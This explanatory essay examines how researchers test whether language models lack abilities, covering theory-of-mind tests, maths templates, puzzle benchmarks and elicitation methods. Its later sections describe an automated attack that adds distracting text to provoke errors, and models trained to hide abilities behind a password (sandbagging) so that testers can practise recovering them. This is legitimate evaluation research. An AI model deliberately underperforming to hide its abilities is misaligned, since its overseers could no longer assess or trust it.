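The reasoning is sound if memorising predicts the failure and real ability rules it out. The multiplication example doesn't quite meet that condition, because 213 × 261 is harder as well as less familiar. Gemma's accuracy fell from 40% on two-digit products to 2.6% on three-digit ones, and people who know the method also make more mistakes on longer problems. A better test of memorising would use a problem that is unfamiliar but no harder. The altered stories about Sam come closer to doing this.

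How much weight these examples deserve also depends on how many alterations Ullman tried. Ullman says the paper doesn't describe every case, so readers can't work out a failure rate. Ullman also chose not to supply a systematic set of variations, because developers could train a model on it and the model would then pass without having learned the general ability. That worry is reasonable, but without such a set, other researchers have only eight examples to work with.

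Kosinski replied that Ullman had chosen two of 40 tasks. He compared tasks that a model fails to white swans and tasks that it solves to black ones, and pointed out that a few white swans don't prove that there are no black swans, or show how common each colour is. This is a good reply to the claim that a model "can't" solve the tasks. But Ullman accepted that the model solved the original tasks. The dispute was over how it solved them, and the altered stories are relevant to that.

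Kosinski's redesigned test was a better answer than the swan argument. Each of the 40 tasks now had a false-belief story and three controls in which the character's belief should be true. In the controls for the popcorn task, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Kosinski also added a reversed version of each of the four stories, with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped. Each of the eight stories had two questions, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would pass the false-belief stories and fail the controls.

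After Kosinski revised the stories, davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60%, and with the controls it fell to 20%. GPT-4 ended at 75%. So Ullman was largely right about davinci-003, whose original score depended heavily on tasks without controls. GPT-4 was much less affected, and in the story with the trusted cousin it gave the right answer 99.6% of the time.

Kosinski compares GPT-4's 75% with six-year-olds' performance, but the scoring was stricter than is usual for children. A model equally likely to get each of a task's 16 questions right would need to answer about 98% of questions correctly to solve 75% of the tasks.

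### Why the transparent bag was hard

Kosinski also suggested that davinci-003 might have failed on transparent containers because it didn't understand transparency. If so, the alteration had added a side demand, and the model failed because of that demand rather than because it couldn't reason about beliefs.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by adding one piece of information at a time. Their stories followed the same pattern. Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They ran 14 such stories 20 times each, and guessing would score 50%.

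| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

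Explaining transparency made no difference, so there is little support for Kosinski's excuse. GPT-4 did improve when told that the character recognised the contents. The last two rows are controls, which show that adding a sentence, or mentioning the character's mind at all, accounts for only part of that improvement.

GPT-4's 90% is hard to explain if the model simply copied the label whenever a question was about a belief. But the added sentence may have removed either a side demand or part of the test itself. Pi and colleagues note that knowing people recognise what they look at is arguably an important part of theory of mind. On that view, GPT-4 had some of the ability but lacked a part that people supply without thinking. For these stories as originally worded, "can't reliably" is right for both models.

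Ullman first published the alterations without testing whether people do supply the missing piece. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, later gave them to 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Both people and models had scored almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories. So the changes were not trivial for people, and a failure on one of the harder ones can't by itself show that a model lacks something people have. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the failures came from following a familiar script or from overlooking physical facts such as transparency.

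Wording can also make a question ambiguous. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) includes a new story about Jake, who is driving to Leiden and can't read. He sees a sign that points left to Leiden and right to Amsterdam. One question is whether he is now relieved, and he presumably isn't. Another is which way he will turn, which the story doesn't settle. A tester who marked "left" as a failure to track Jake's beliefs would therefore have to explain what the right answer was.

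In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) accept that items built to trip models up may make side demands, testing general reasoning more than theory of mind. They also think that researchers who report success and those who report failure have been answering different questions. The first group usually asks whether a model gives the answers people give, while the second asks whether it reaches them in the way people do, so both could be right. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass the mirror test used to study self-recognition in animals without recognising itself.

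### A wrong answer caused by caution

Another of Strachan and colleagues' experiments shows that the way a test is marked can add a hidden side demand. In a faux pas story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

GPT-4 did clearly worse than people on this test, and GPT-3.5 scored close to zero. Of 349 responses, only two stated that the speaker did know. In nearly all the errors, the model answered that the story didn't give enough information to be sure, which is literally true. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every question right. GPT-4 could make the inference, and had failed because it didn't commit to an answer.

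The same test made a weaker model look better than it was. Meta's LLaMA2-70B beat the human participants, with a perfect score in all but one run. Since the expected answer is always no, a model that tends to assume ignorance will do very well, and follow-up experiments suggested that LLaMA2-70B was doing this.

Those results make a faux pas score weak evidence for a broad conclusion. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) cites an earlier faux pas test as part of its case against advanced reasoning in language models. The best models in that test scored 0.4, while children aged nine to eleven scored 0.82. Those were older models, and they may have failed for different reasons than GPT-4 did. But the test didn't include a question about likelihood, so we can't tell from the score whether a model is unable to make the inference or just doesn't commit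 to it.

### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a widely used set of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only the four basic operations. By 2024 models were doing well on it, perhaps partly because the questions were in their training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

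Most of the models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. That is a claim of "can't", and some of their own results count against it, such as the negligible drop for GPT-4o.

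They also thought it telling that a model's score varied so much between the 50 sets of 100 questions. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But a gap of that size needs no special explanation. If a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}=4\text{ percentage points}$$

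and the highest and lowest of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. If some templates are much easier than others, the expected gap is smaller, so 12 or 15 points is roughly what an imperfect model would produce.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the 50 new scores. If these results were independent, chance would probably not explain them. But every model answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, all the models would tend to score higher on them.

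Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found a reason to think they were easier. Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the new numbers in a similar range. In the published questions, though, the numbers were larger overall than in the originals, and larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. To separate the two effects, Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models and fitted an equation to each model's results:

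$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,v+\beta_2\,\gamma+u_t$$

Here $v$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ lets each template have its own difficulty. $\gamma$ measures the size of a question's numbers. It is the sum of their base-10 logarithms minus the average sum across questions. Before the average is subtracted, a problem containing 8, 25 and 400 scores 4.9, and one containing 9, 75 and 900 scores 5.8. If $\beta_1$ is still clearly negative once $\gamma$ is in the equation, the model does worse on the new versions for some reason other than bigger numbers.

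Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change without the term for number size, and adding the term removed the effect in half of those eight. For five of the eight, the effect also stopped being significant under all four alternative prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program instead of a worked answer.

This seriously weakens the claim that changing the numbers exposes a general lack of reasoning. The other 12 models may still have been affected, but the evidence for them is weak because a real fall of two or three points is very hard to detect with only 100 original questions.

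Długosz and colleagues left out the most dramatic part of *GSM-Symbolic*, which tested problems with an added clause that looks relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell by up to 65 percentage points, a drop too large for any reasonable statistical correction to remove.

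A careful reader might assume that the small kiwis matter, because school problems rarely include useless facts. Mirzadeh and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by including worked examples in the prompt that also contained irrelevant information, and the models still struggled. For the worst-affected models, the result supports "can't reliably" on problems with a distracting clause, but not "can't do school mathematics", since they solved most of the problems when the clause was absent. A human score on the same problems would show whether people make this sort of error too.

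Both studies used models released by 2024, most of them small, so their results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. In the July 2026 tests with paired everyday questions, changing a word or two still caused errors in newer models, but those questions didn't involve arithmetic.

### Letter strings and counting

If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved puzzles like this about as well as people or better.

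Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models relied on knowing the ordinary alphabet. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they shuffled the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new order in the prompt. For example, if the new alphabet begins *q m a t z b k r* and *qmat* changes to *qmaz*, then *atzb* should change to *atzk*. People still did well on the altered puzzles, while the GPT models' scores fell sharply. Unlike Ullman's first tests, this study had a human comparison from the start, so it is much harder to dismiss the new puzzles as unfair.

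Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered puzzles also require counting, which language models were known to be bad at. A model has seen the order of the ordinary alphabet many times, but with a shuffled one it has to find a letter's position in a list and count along from there. When the researchers gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to do the counting, it did about as well as people.

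Code can find the letter that comes after *b*, but the model still has to find the rule, which is to replace the last letter with the next one. So this result refutes the claim that GPT-4 can't find analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell's original finding still holds for models without code. A person solves the puzzle by glancing at the list, but a user who gives it to a model without tools will get more wrong answers than with the ordinary alphabet, whether the model's weakness is in analogy or in counting.

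Bonial and colleagues take lower scores on tests of this kind as a sign that models can't apply knowledge in new settings. They cite an experiment in which models scored lower on arithmetic in base 9, where 35 + 48 is 84, than on ordinary arithmetic. But the models did better than chance, as Bonial and colleagues acknowledge, so "can't" is too strong. Base 9 is also harder for anyone who grew up with base 10. To tell how much of the models' drop comes from poor generalisation, we would need to compare it with the drop in people's scores under the same time limit and with the same practice.

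### Looking for words that cause errors

In all three disputes, researchers altered questions to test an explanation. Other researchers search for any wording that makes a model fail, whatever the reason. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), by Meghana Rajeev and colleagues, describes CatAttack, an automated system in which one model adds text to a maths problem, a second tries to solve the altered problem, and a third checks whether the answer is now wrong. If it isn't, the first model tries again.

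The researchers started with 2,000 problems and dropped those that the second model, DeepSeek V3, already got wrong, which left about 1,600. The system found a harmful addition for roughly a third of these, and about a fifth of those additions also caused DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, to fail. So the search succeeded against R1 on about 7% of the 1,600 problems, after many discarded attempts.

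The researchers took three sentences from the successes, choosing ones that could follow any problem. One was a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the researchers reported that adding it more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Another was a question about whether the answer could be around 175. A reader might take that question as a hint from someone who has seen the answer, so it isn't really irrelevant.

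Doubling an error rate matters less when the rate starts low. A model whose error rate rises from 2% to 4% still gets 96% of problems right with the cat text in the prompt. The result shows that irrelevant text can cause a model to make mistakes, and that some of this text does so on many problems, but it doesn't show that the model often errs when someone asks the question plainly.

The two quantities are easy to define. Let $p(x,w)$ be the chance that a model fails item $x$ when the tester uses wording $w$. Then

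$$\text{plain failure rate}=\mathrm{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{E}_{w}\big[p(x,w)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{provoked failure rate}=\mathrm{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{w\in W}p(x,w)\Big]$$

The first failure rate is an average over the wordings that users ordinarily choose. The second, the provoked failure rate, is the rate on the worst wording in the set $W$ that the searcher tried. Adding wordings to $W$ can raise the provoked rate but never lower it, so that rate means little unless the searcher reports how many wordings they tried.

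Anyone who searches for wordings that provoke wrong answers also has to test the chosen ones on new problems. The wording that caused the most wrong answers in the search probably did so partly by luck, so its effect will shrink on new problems because of regression to the mean.

A much simpler way to provoke wrong answers is to ask "Are you sure?" after the model has answered. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Philippe Laban and colleagues tested ten models this way on seven classification tasks. On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% between the first answer and the last.

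Some changes were improvements, so what matters is which answers the model abandons. If its first answers have accuracy $a$, it abandons right answers at a rate $c$ and corrects wrong ones at a rate $w$, the change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,w-a\,c$$

If a model is right 80% of the time, the follow-up improves accuracy only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones. A model that changes its answers at random will lose accuracy, and it will lose more if it was more accurate to begin with.

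In ordinary conversation, people who ask "Are you sure?" usually have some doubt, so a listener may also reasonably treat the follow-up as evidence. A pupil who gives in when a teacher asks it still knows the multiplication table. The follow-up didn't affect the model's first answers, so the failure rate without it applies to people who read only those answers, but not to people who habitually challenge every one.

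Buyers sometimes need to know about provoked errors. If the firm's model reads invoices from strangers, a dishonest supplier could add a sentence meant to mislead it, so the provoked failure rate is the relevant one. If only the firm's own staff write the prompts, the plain rate is a much better guide.

### Giving people the same test

The disputes over the popcorn and letter-string problems were partly about how people do on the altered versions. A fair comparison between people and models requires more than giving both the same questions.

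*Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Andrew Lampinen, 2024) examines earlier research that compared language models with people on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The dogs that the boy near the trees feeds bark." The inner verb, "feeds", has to agree with "boy", not with the nearby "trees", and the outer verb, "bark", has to agree with "dogs". The earlier research found that models handled the hardest of these sentences less reliably than people did. But the people had received instructions and training, while the models had seen only the test sentences.

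Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, which was much less material than the human training contained. With preparation more nearly equal, the models did consistently better than the people had, reversing the original comparison. They also continued to do well on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people. Lampinen then reanalysed the earlier human data and found that people might not have been above chance on the difficult sentences when they first met them. The original study correctly measured how models do without instructions, but it didn't show that people can handle these sentences and models can't.

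The psychologist Chaz Firestone had made the general case in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), mostly about programs that recognise images. When people make a strange mistake, psychologists look for a limit on their performance, such as poor eyesight or a short memory, before deciding that they lack the underlying ability. Firestone argued that researchers should do the same for machines. They can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or adapt the task to suit each. For example, a program that has to choose a label from a fixed list may call a meaningless pattern an armadillo. The fair comparison is with a person who has to choose from the same list, because a person who can say "that's just a pattern" seems far more sensible.

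A researcher who adapts the task to each side could abuse this by adjusting the model's version until the model passed. As with Kevin in his dark room, the excuse for failure has to be testable. Removing the supposed limit should improve the score more than an equally large change that leaves the limit in place. Pi and colleagues used control sentences to make this comparison for the transparent container.

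### Everyday reasoning in people and models

Critics often assume that people and models fail for different reasons. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) uses altered questions and other evidence to argue that language models lack robust competence in many reasoning tasks. According to Fodor, people slip because of limited memory or lapses of attention, while models fail because they learned superficial patterns instead of the structure of the problem.

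Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that assumption on simple everyday scenes. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another version the soup is on the table, so it should get colder. They gave 433 such prompts to 46 models, and 142 people each answered some of them.

People were right 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. The best model with downloadable weights was about as accurate as people. One-word changes caused errors in both people and models. Both did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. They also did better on a question about being north of a city than on the same question about a painting.

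The human errors weren't just lapses of attention. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of people and, later in the same session, repeated the questions each person had missed. Those who had missed a question the first time were much more likely to miss it the second time, and some wrote explanations defending the wrong answer.

Some of these errors may be sensible readings of odd stories. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people answered that the coffee would get colder. When it was stew, fewer than 1% did. Nearly all of them probably know that stew cools, but assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat it, since the story gives no other reason to mention the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their questions have some inherent ambiguity, which is why they asked for the more likely ending. If the marking is too strict for people, it is also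 too strict for models, so the scores of 71% for people and 87% for GPT-5.2 both understate how well they understand what happens in a kitchen.

The comparison still undermines the common argument that a model isn't really reasoning if changing one irrelevant word changes its answer, since the same argument would apply to the people in this study. Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the internals of some of the models with downloadable weights. When they switched off small components that responded to particular content, such as "painting" or "mountain", the models' answers became less like people's. Switching off components that responded to abstract relations, such as "north of", had less effect. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns. They couldn't run this test on closed models such as GPT-5.2, and they make no firm claim about how those models reach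 their answers.

### When human error is no excuse

If most people fail an altered question, a model's failure on it can't show that the model lacks an ability people have. A similar caution applies to the car wash question, which more than a quarter of the people in Opper's survey got wrong.

A buyer instead wants to know whether the model is accurate enough for the job. If a firm needs 99% of its invoices processed correctly, a model that gets 90% right falls short, even if the firm's clerks also get 90% right. After learning the clerks' accuracy, the firm might lower its threshold or check their work more carefully, but the model would still get 10% of the invoices wrong.

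Equal error rates can also have different consequences. If three clerks each independently get 10% of invoices wrong, at least two of them will be wrong about the same invoice less than 3% of the time. Three copies of a model that always fails on the same 10% will all be wrong together, so a vote won't help. Studdiford and Lupyan found that even different models tended to make the same errors, so buying from a second company may help less than the firm expects. For the drug-dose system, the operator would want to know how often the model is wrong, whether anything in the hospital's usual wording makes it worse, and whether a nurse checking the dose is likely to make the same mistake.

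## Trying harder to get the right answer before saying a model cannot

A firm can find out whether a model is reliable enough by measuring how often it fails. But saying that a model *can't* do a task means that no reasonable way of asking works, so the tester has to have searched for one that does and not found it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) doesn't count a prompt as reasonable if it supplies the ability being tested. When the task is to translate single French words into English, a tester may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary.

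### Other explanations for a failure

*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) advises social scientists to work through the possible causes of a failure before drawing conclusions from it. The task may be beyond every language model, or only beyond this one, perhaps because the training data contained too little of a particular language. The prompt may be poor. The model may also be able to do the task but refuse, or distort its answer, because of training meant to make it helpful and harmless. Some models have refused a task because the prompt contained an irrelevant racial stereotype.

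Side demands and faulty tests belong on the list too. Before blaming language models in general, a tester can check for five other explanations:

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Only this model fails | Try models of other sizes and from other companies |
| The model refuses or holds back | Read the answers, reword the request, or try a model with different safety training |
| The prompt is poor | Try other instructions and examples |
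| The test makes a side demand | Remove the demand and keep the question |
| The test is faulty | Confirm that every item has a solution and that the marking accepts it |

Argyle and colleagues warn that a researcher may take a poor prompt's failure as proof of a basic limit, or may keep rewriting prompts for a model that will never manage the task. They seem to make the first mistake themselves when they list counting the Rs in "strawberry" among tasks beyond any language model, because several models had publicly failed it. Models read tokens instead of letters, so a tester should at least ask them to spell the word out before counting.

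*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) measures the effect of a side demand by testing one ability in two formats. The model either produces an answer or chooses between options. If $a$ is the accuracy in each format, the gap is

$$\log\frac{a_{\text{choose}}}{1-a_{\text{choose}}}-\log\frac{a_{\text{produce}}}{1-a_{\text{produce}}}$$

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. A format that hardly affects a large model can therefore make a small one look incapable.

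An early mistake can also spoil a later step that the model could have done. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) splits ten picture and video tasks into smaller steps. In one task, a model might fail to put several views in order because it has no grasp of time, or because it misjudged where the camera was. Giving a model the right answer to one of that task's six steps raised its final accuracy from 27% to 65%. Across 12 models, supplying the right answers to earlier steps removed 54% of the errors on tasks that required reasoning. About three-quarters of the errors on spatial and temporal tasks remained, so those errors look more like real weaknesses in the models.

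The researchers also tried supplying wrong answers to the earlier steps. On the reasoning tasks, 10 of the 12 models did better with the wrong answers than with none, so some of the benefit must have come from seeing what the steps were.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 a team at Apple published a widely reported argument that reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer, have a basic limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

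- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space, in $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
- River Crossing: get $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
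- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move. One illegal move meant failure. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves), but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks (255 moves). Claude also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

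Two other results suggested that the length of the answers didn't fully explain the collapse. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle, they still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

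### The objections

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment mostly written by Claude Opus. Its most damaging objection was that some of the river crossings were impossible. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the marking program counted every attempt at those versions as a failure.

Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a revised version, explaining that such puzzles need a larger boat. They kept their conclusion because the models had mostly collapsed by three pairs. That is a fair defence of the finding, but solving the puzzles before using them would have exposed the error.

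Lawsen also objected that long solutions might not fit within the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the sizes above 12. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long."

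The model probably stopped early in some runs, but that doesn't fit the typical failure. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came after 40 or 50 moves. If the model had only stopped early, it would have left a short list of correct moves.

A constant error rate, adding up over a longer solution, isn't enough to explain the collapse. If "nearly perfect" at five disks means 95%, and every move is equally likely to go wrong, Claude should solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time ($0.95^{255/31}$), but its success rate fell much more sharply than that.

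Shojaee and colleagues tested the role of chance by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it still collapsed. In Blocks World, however, R1 collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero, but with the usual randomness it got 44% right at that size and didn't collapse until 30. Testing only at temperature zero would have put the limit far too low.

The third objection was about the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data. They compared themselves to a maths teacher who asks students to integrate by hand and isn't interested in whether software can do it.

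The program for 15 disks is the same as the program for three, and it is a standard textbook example, so writing it doesn't show that a model can carry out 32,767 moves. But anyone with a computer can use it to solve the puzzle. The original finding is therefore about carrying out a long procedure in writing, without tools, rather than working out how to solve the puzzle.

The result with the supplied procedures also has a weakness. The procedure for Checker Jumping was a trial-and-error search that backs up after each dead end. Following it could take many more steps than the solution itself, so it may not have helped anyone. The Tower of Hanoi procedure leads directly to the answer, so the lack of improvement there is more informative.

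### The reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ten trials per puzzle size. They let it solve Tower of Hanoi in stages, a few moves per answer. It still failed consistently with around eight disks or more, which is good evidence that output length was not the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that no answer reached the 30,000-token limit.

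On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini mostly succeeded on puzzles that had a solution, even with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. It had little difficulty with the small puzzles that use a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that Claude had failed, so that failure was not due to a limit on reasoning models in general.

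Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further with Tower of Hanoi. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't do long reasoning, and called it separately for each move. Every prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. A program threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the model gets a step right with probability $p$, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right with a lead of $k$ votes is

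$$\left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right]^{-s}$$

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that there is only one competing wrong answer. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chance of a perfect solution is practically zero without voting, about 35% if the winning answer must lead by two votes, and 99.9% if it must lead by three. The actual run had no errors.

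| Test | Procedure in the prompt | Form of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | No | All moves at once | Collapse at around 8 disks |
| Shojaee and colleagues | Yes | All moves at once | Collapse at about the same size |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | No | A few moves at a time | Failure from around 8 disks |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Yes | One move at a time, with voting | 20 disks without an error |
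| Lawsen | No | A program | 15 disks, few trials |

The models differ between rows, so the table isn't a controlled experiment. It does suggest that the procedure and the smaller stages weren't enough separately but were enough together, with voting. In the million-move run, though, the surrounding program kept track of the model's place and counted the votes. Meyerson and colleagues point out that they tested carrying out instructions, not finding the strategy. In the remaining errors, *LEAD* (2026) distinguishes choosing the wrong move from losing track of the disks by having the model give each move and the resulting position.

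The original finding now supports only a narrower claim, that leading reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long Tower of Hanoi solutions unaided. The claim that they can't solve the puzzle doesn't hold up, and the evidence for a general barrier to reasoning is weak. The models tested were released by mid-2025, so the results provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

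### How much difference the method makes

Changing the prompt has revealed abilities that models seemed to lack. In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested Google's PaLM on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen for their difficulty. One of these, Web of Lies, is a yes-or-no puzzle about who is telling the truth. With ordinary worked examples in the prompt, PaLM got about 50% at every model size, the same as guessing, so a tester could reasonably have concluded that it couldn't do the task. When the examples showed step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from about 45% for the smallest model to nearly 100% for the largest.

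Newer models often reason step by step without being told to, so testers now gain more by changing the tools, the reasoning budget or the training than by asking for step-by-step reasoning. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), a tool for running code raised models' final scores by up to 19.3 percentage points. But their written reasoning became shallower, so the tool may lower scores on tests where the argument is graded rather than the answer.

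A larger reasoning budget can raise a model from failure to near-perfect accuracy, as it did for GPT-5 on long multiplication, but it doesn't always help. Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning at equal token budgets. The models without it did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the largest.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites METR research in which elicitation mattered much more than model version on some tasks. It concludes that unless testers report how they elicited a capability, their claim about it is only a claim about one test set-up.

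Very little further training can be enough to bring out an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, in models with billions, can recover up to half of the performance that full training would add. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses no further training. It takes a pattern of internal activity associated with mathematical reasoning from a small Qwen model and applies it to a larger one that hasn't had the final stages of training. The larger model then performs nearly as well as its fully trained version.

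### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

If a model fails, receives further training and then succeeds, the training may have drawn out an ability or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that the two cases can look identical beforehand, and that accuracy can rise with more examples in both. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the examples:

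$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_i-L_{\text{final}}\right]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The higher the probability the model assigned to the right answer, the lower the loss. A probability of 50% gives a loss of one bit.

Suppose two models both start by guessing on yes-or-no questions and finish with a loss of 0.1 bits, but the first improves suddenly after five examples and the second after 500. The first has absorbed about 4.5 bits and the second about 450. The small number suggests the first model already had most of what it needed. *Bits That Count* reports real cases in which a model reached much of its best performance by absorbing a few bits from a single example.

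The measure is an imperfect test of whether the model already had the ability, because a few bits might also be enough to teach a very simple rule, and some early improvement may come from learning the answer format.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Researchers rarely know for certain that a model has an ability it isn't showing, so Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the good performance without the password.

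The most effective method was further training on good answers. For programming and mathematics, where answers are long, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually restored performance in others, even when they had different passwords. Answers from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many were used.

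Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, was less dependable. It recovered most of the ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the weak model was so bad that the model trained to imitate it produced few right answers to reward.

These experiments let a tester check a method before relying on it. If a method can't recover a hidden ability that the tester knows is there, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that none exists. A method that passes this check may still fail elsewhere, because a password is a simple switch, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out. In a small experiment, models that had the password from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock.

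### Answers a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for factual knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's answers. They asked three small models roughly 1,700 questions about who people married, who wrote books, who made products and which record labels musicians were on. Each model answered every question 1,000 times with random sampling turned on.

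The researchers measured knowledge by pairing right and wrong answers to each question and counting how often the right one scored higher. One kind of score used only the probabilities that the model gives to its output, including the probability of "True" when it is asked whether an answer is correct. The other came from a simple classifier, trained on other questions to score answers from the model's internal activity. Measured knowledge was higher with the classifier in all three models, by 40% on average, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

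On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to each list. On 9% of all the questions, or about one in six of those the model always missed, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. If a list held 100 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first only about 1% of the time.

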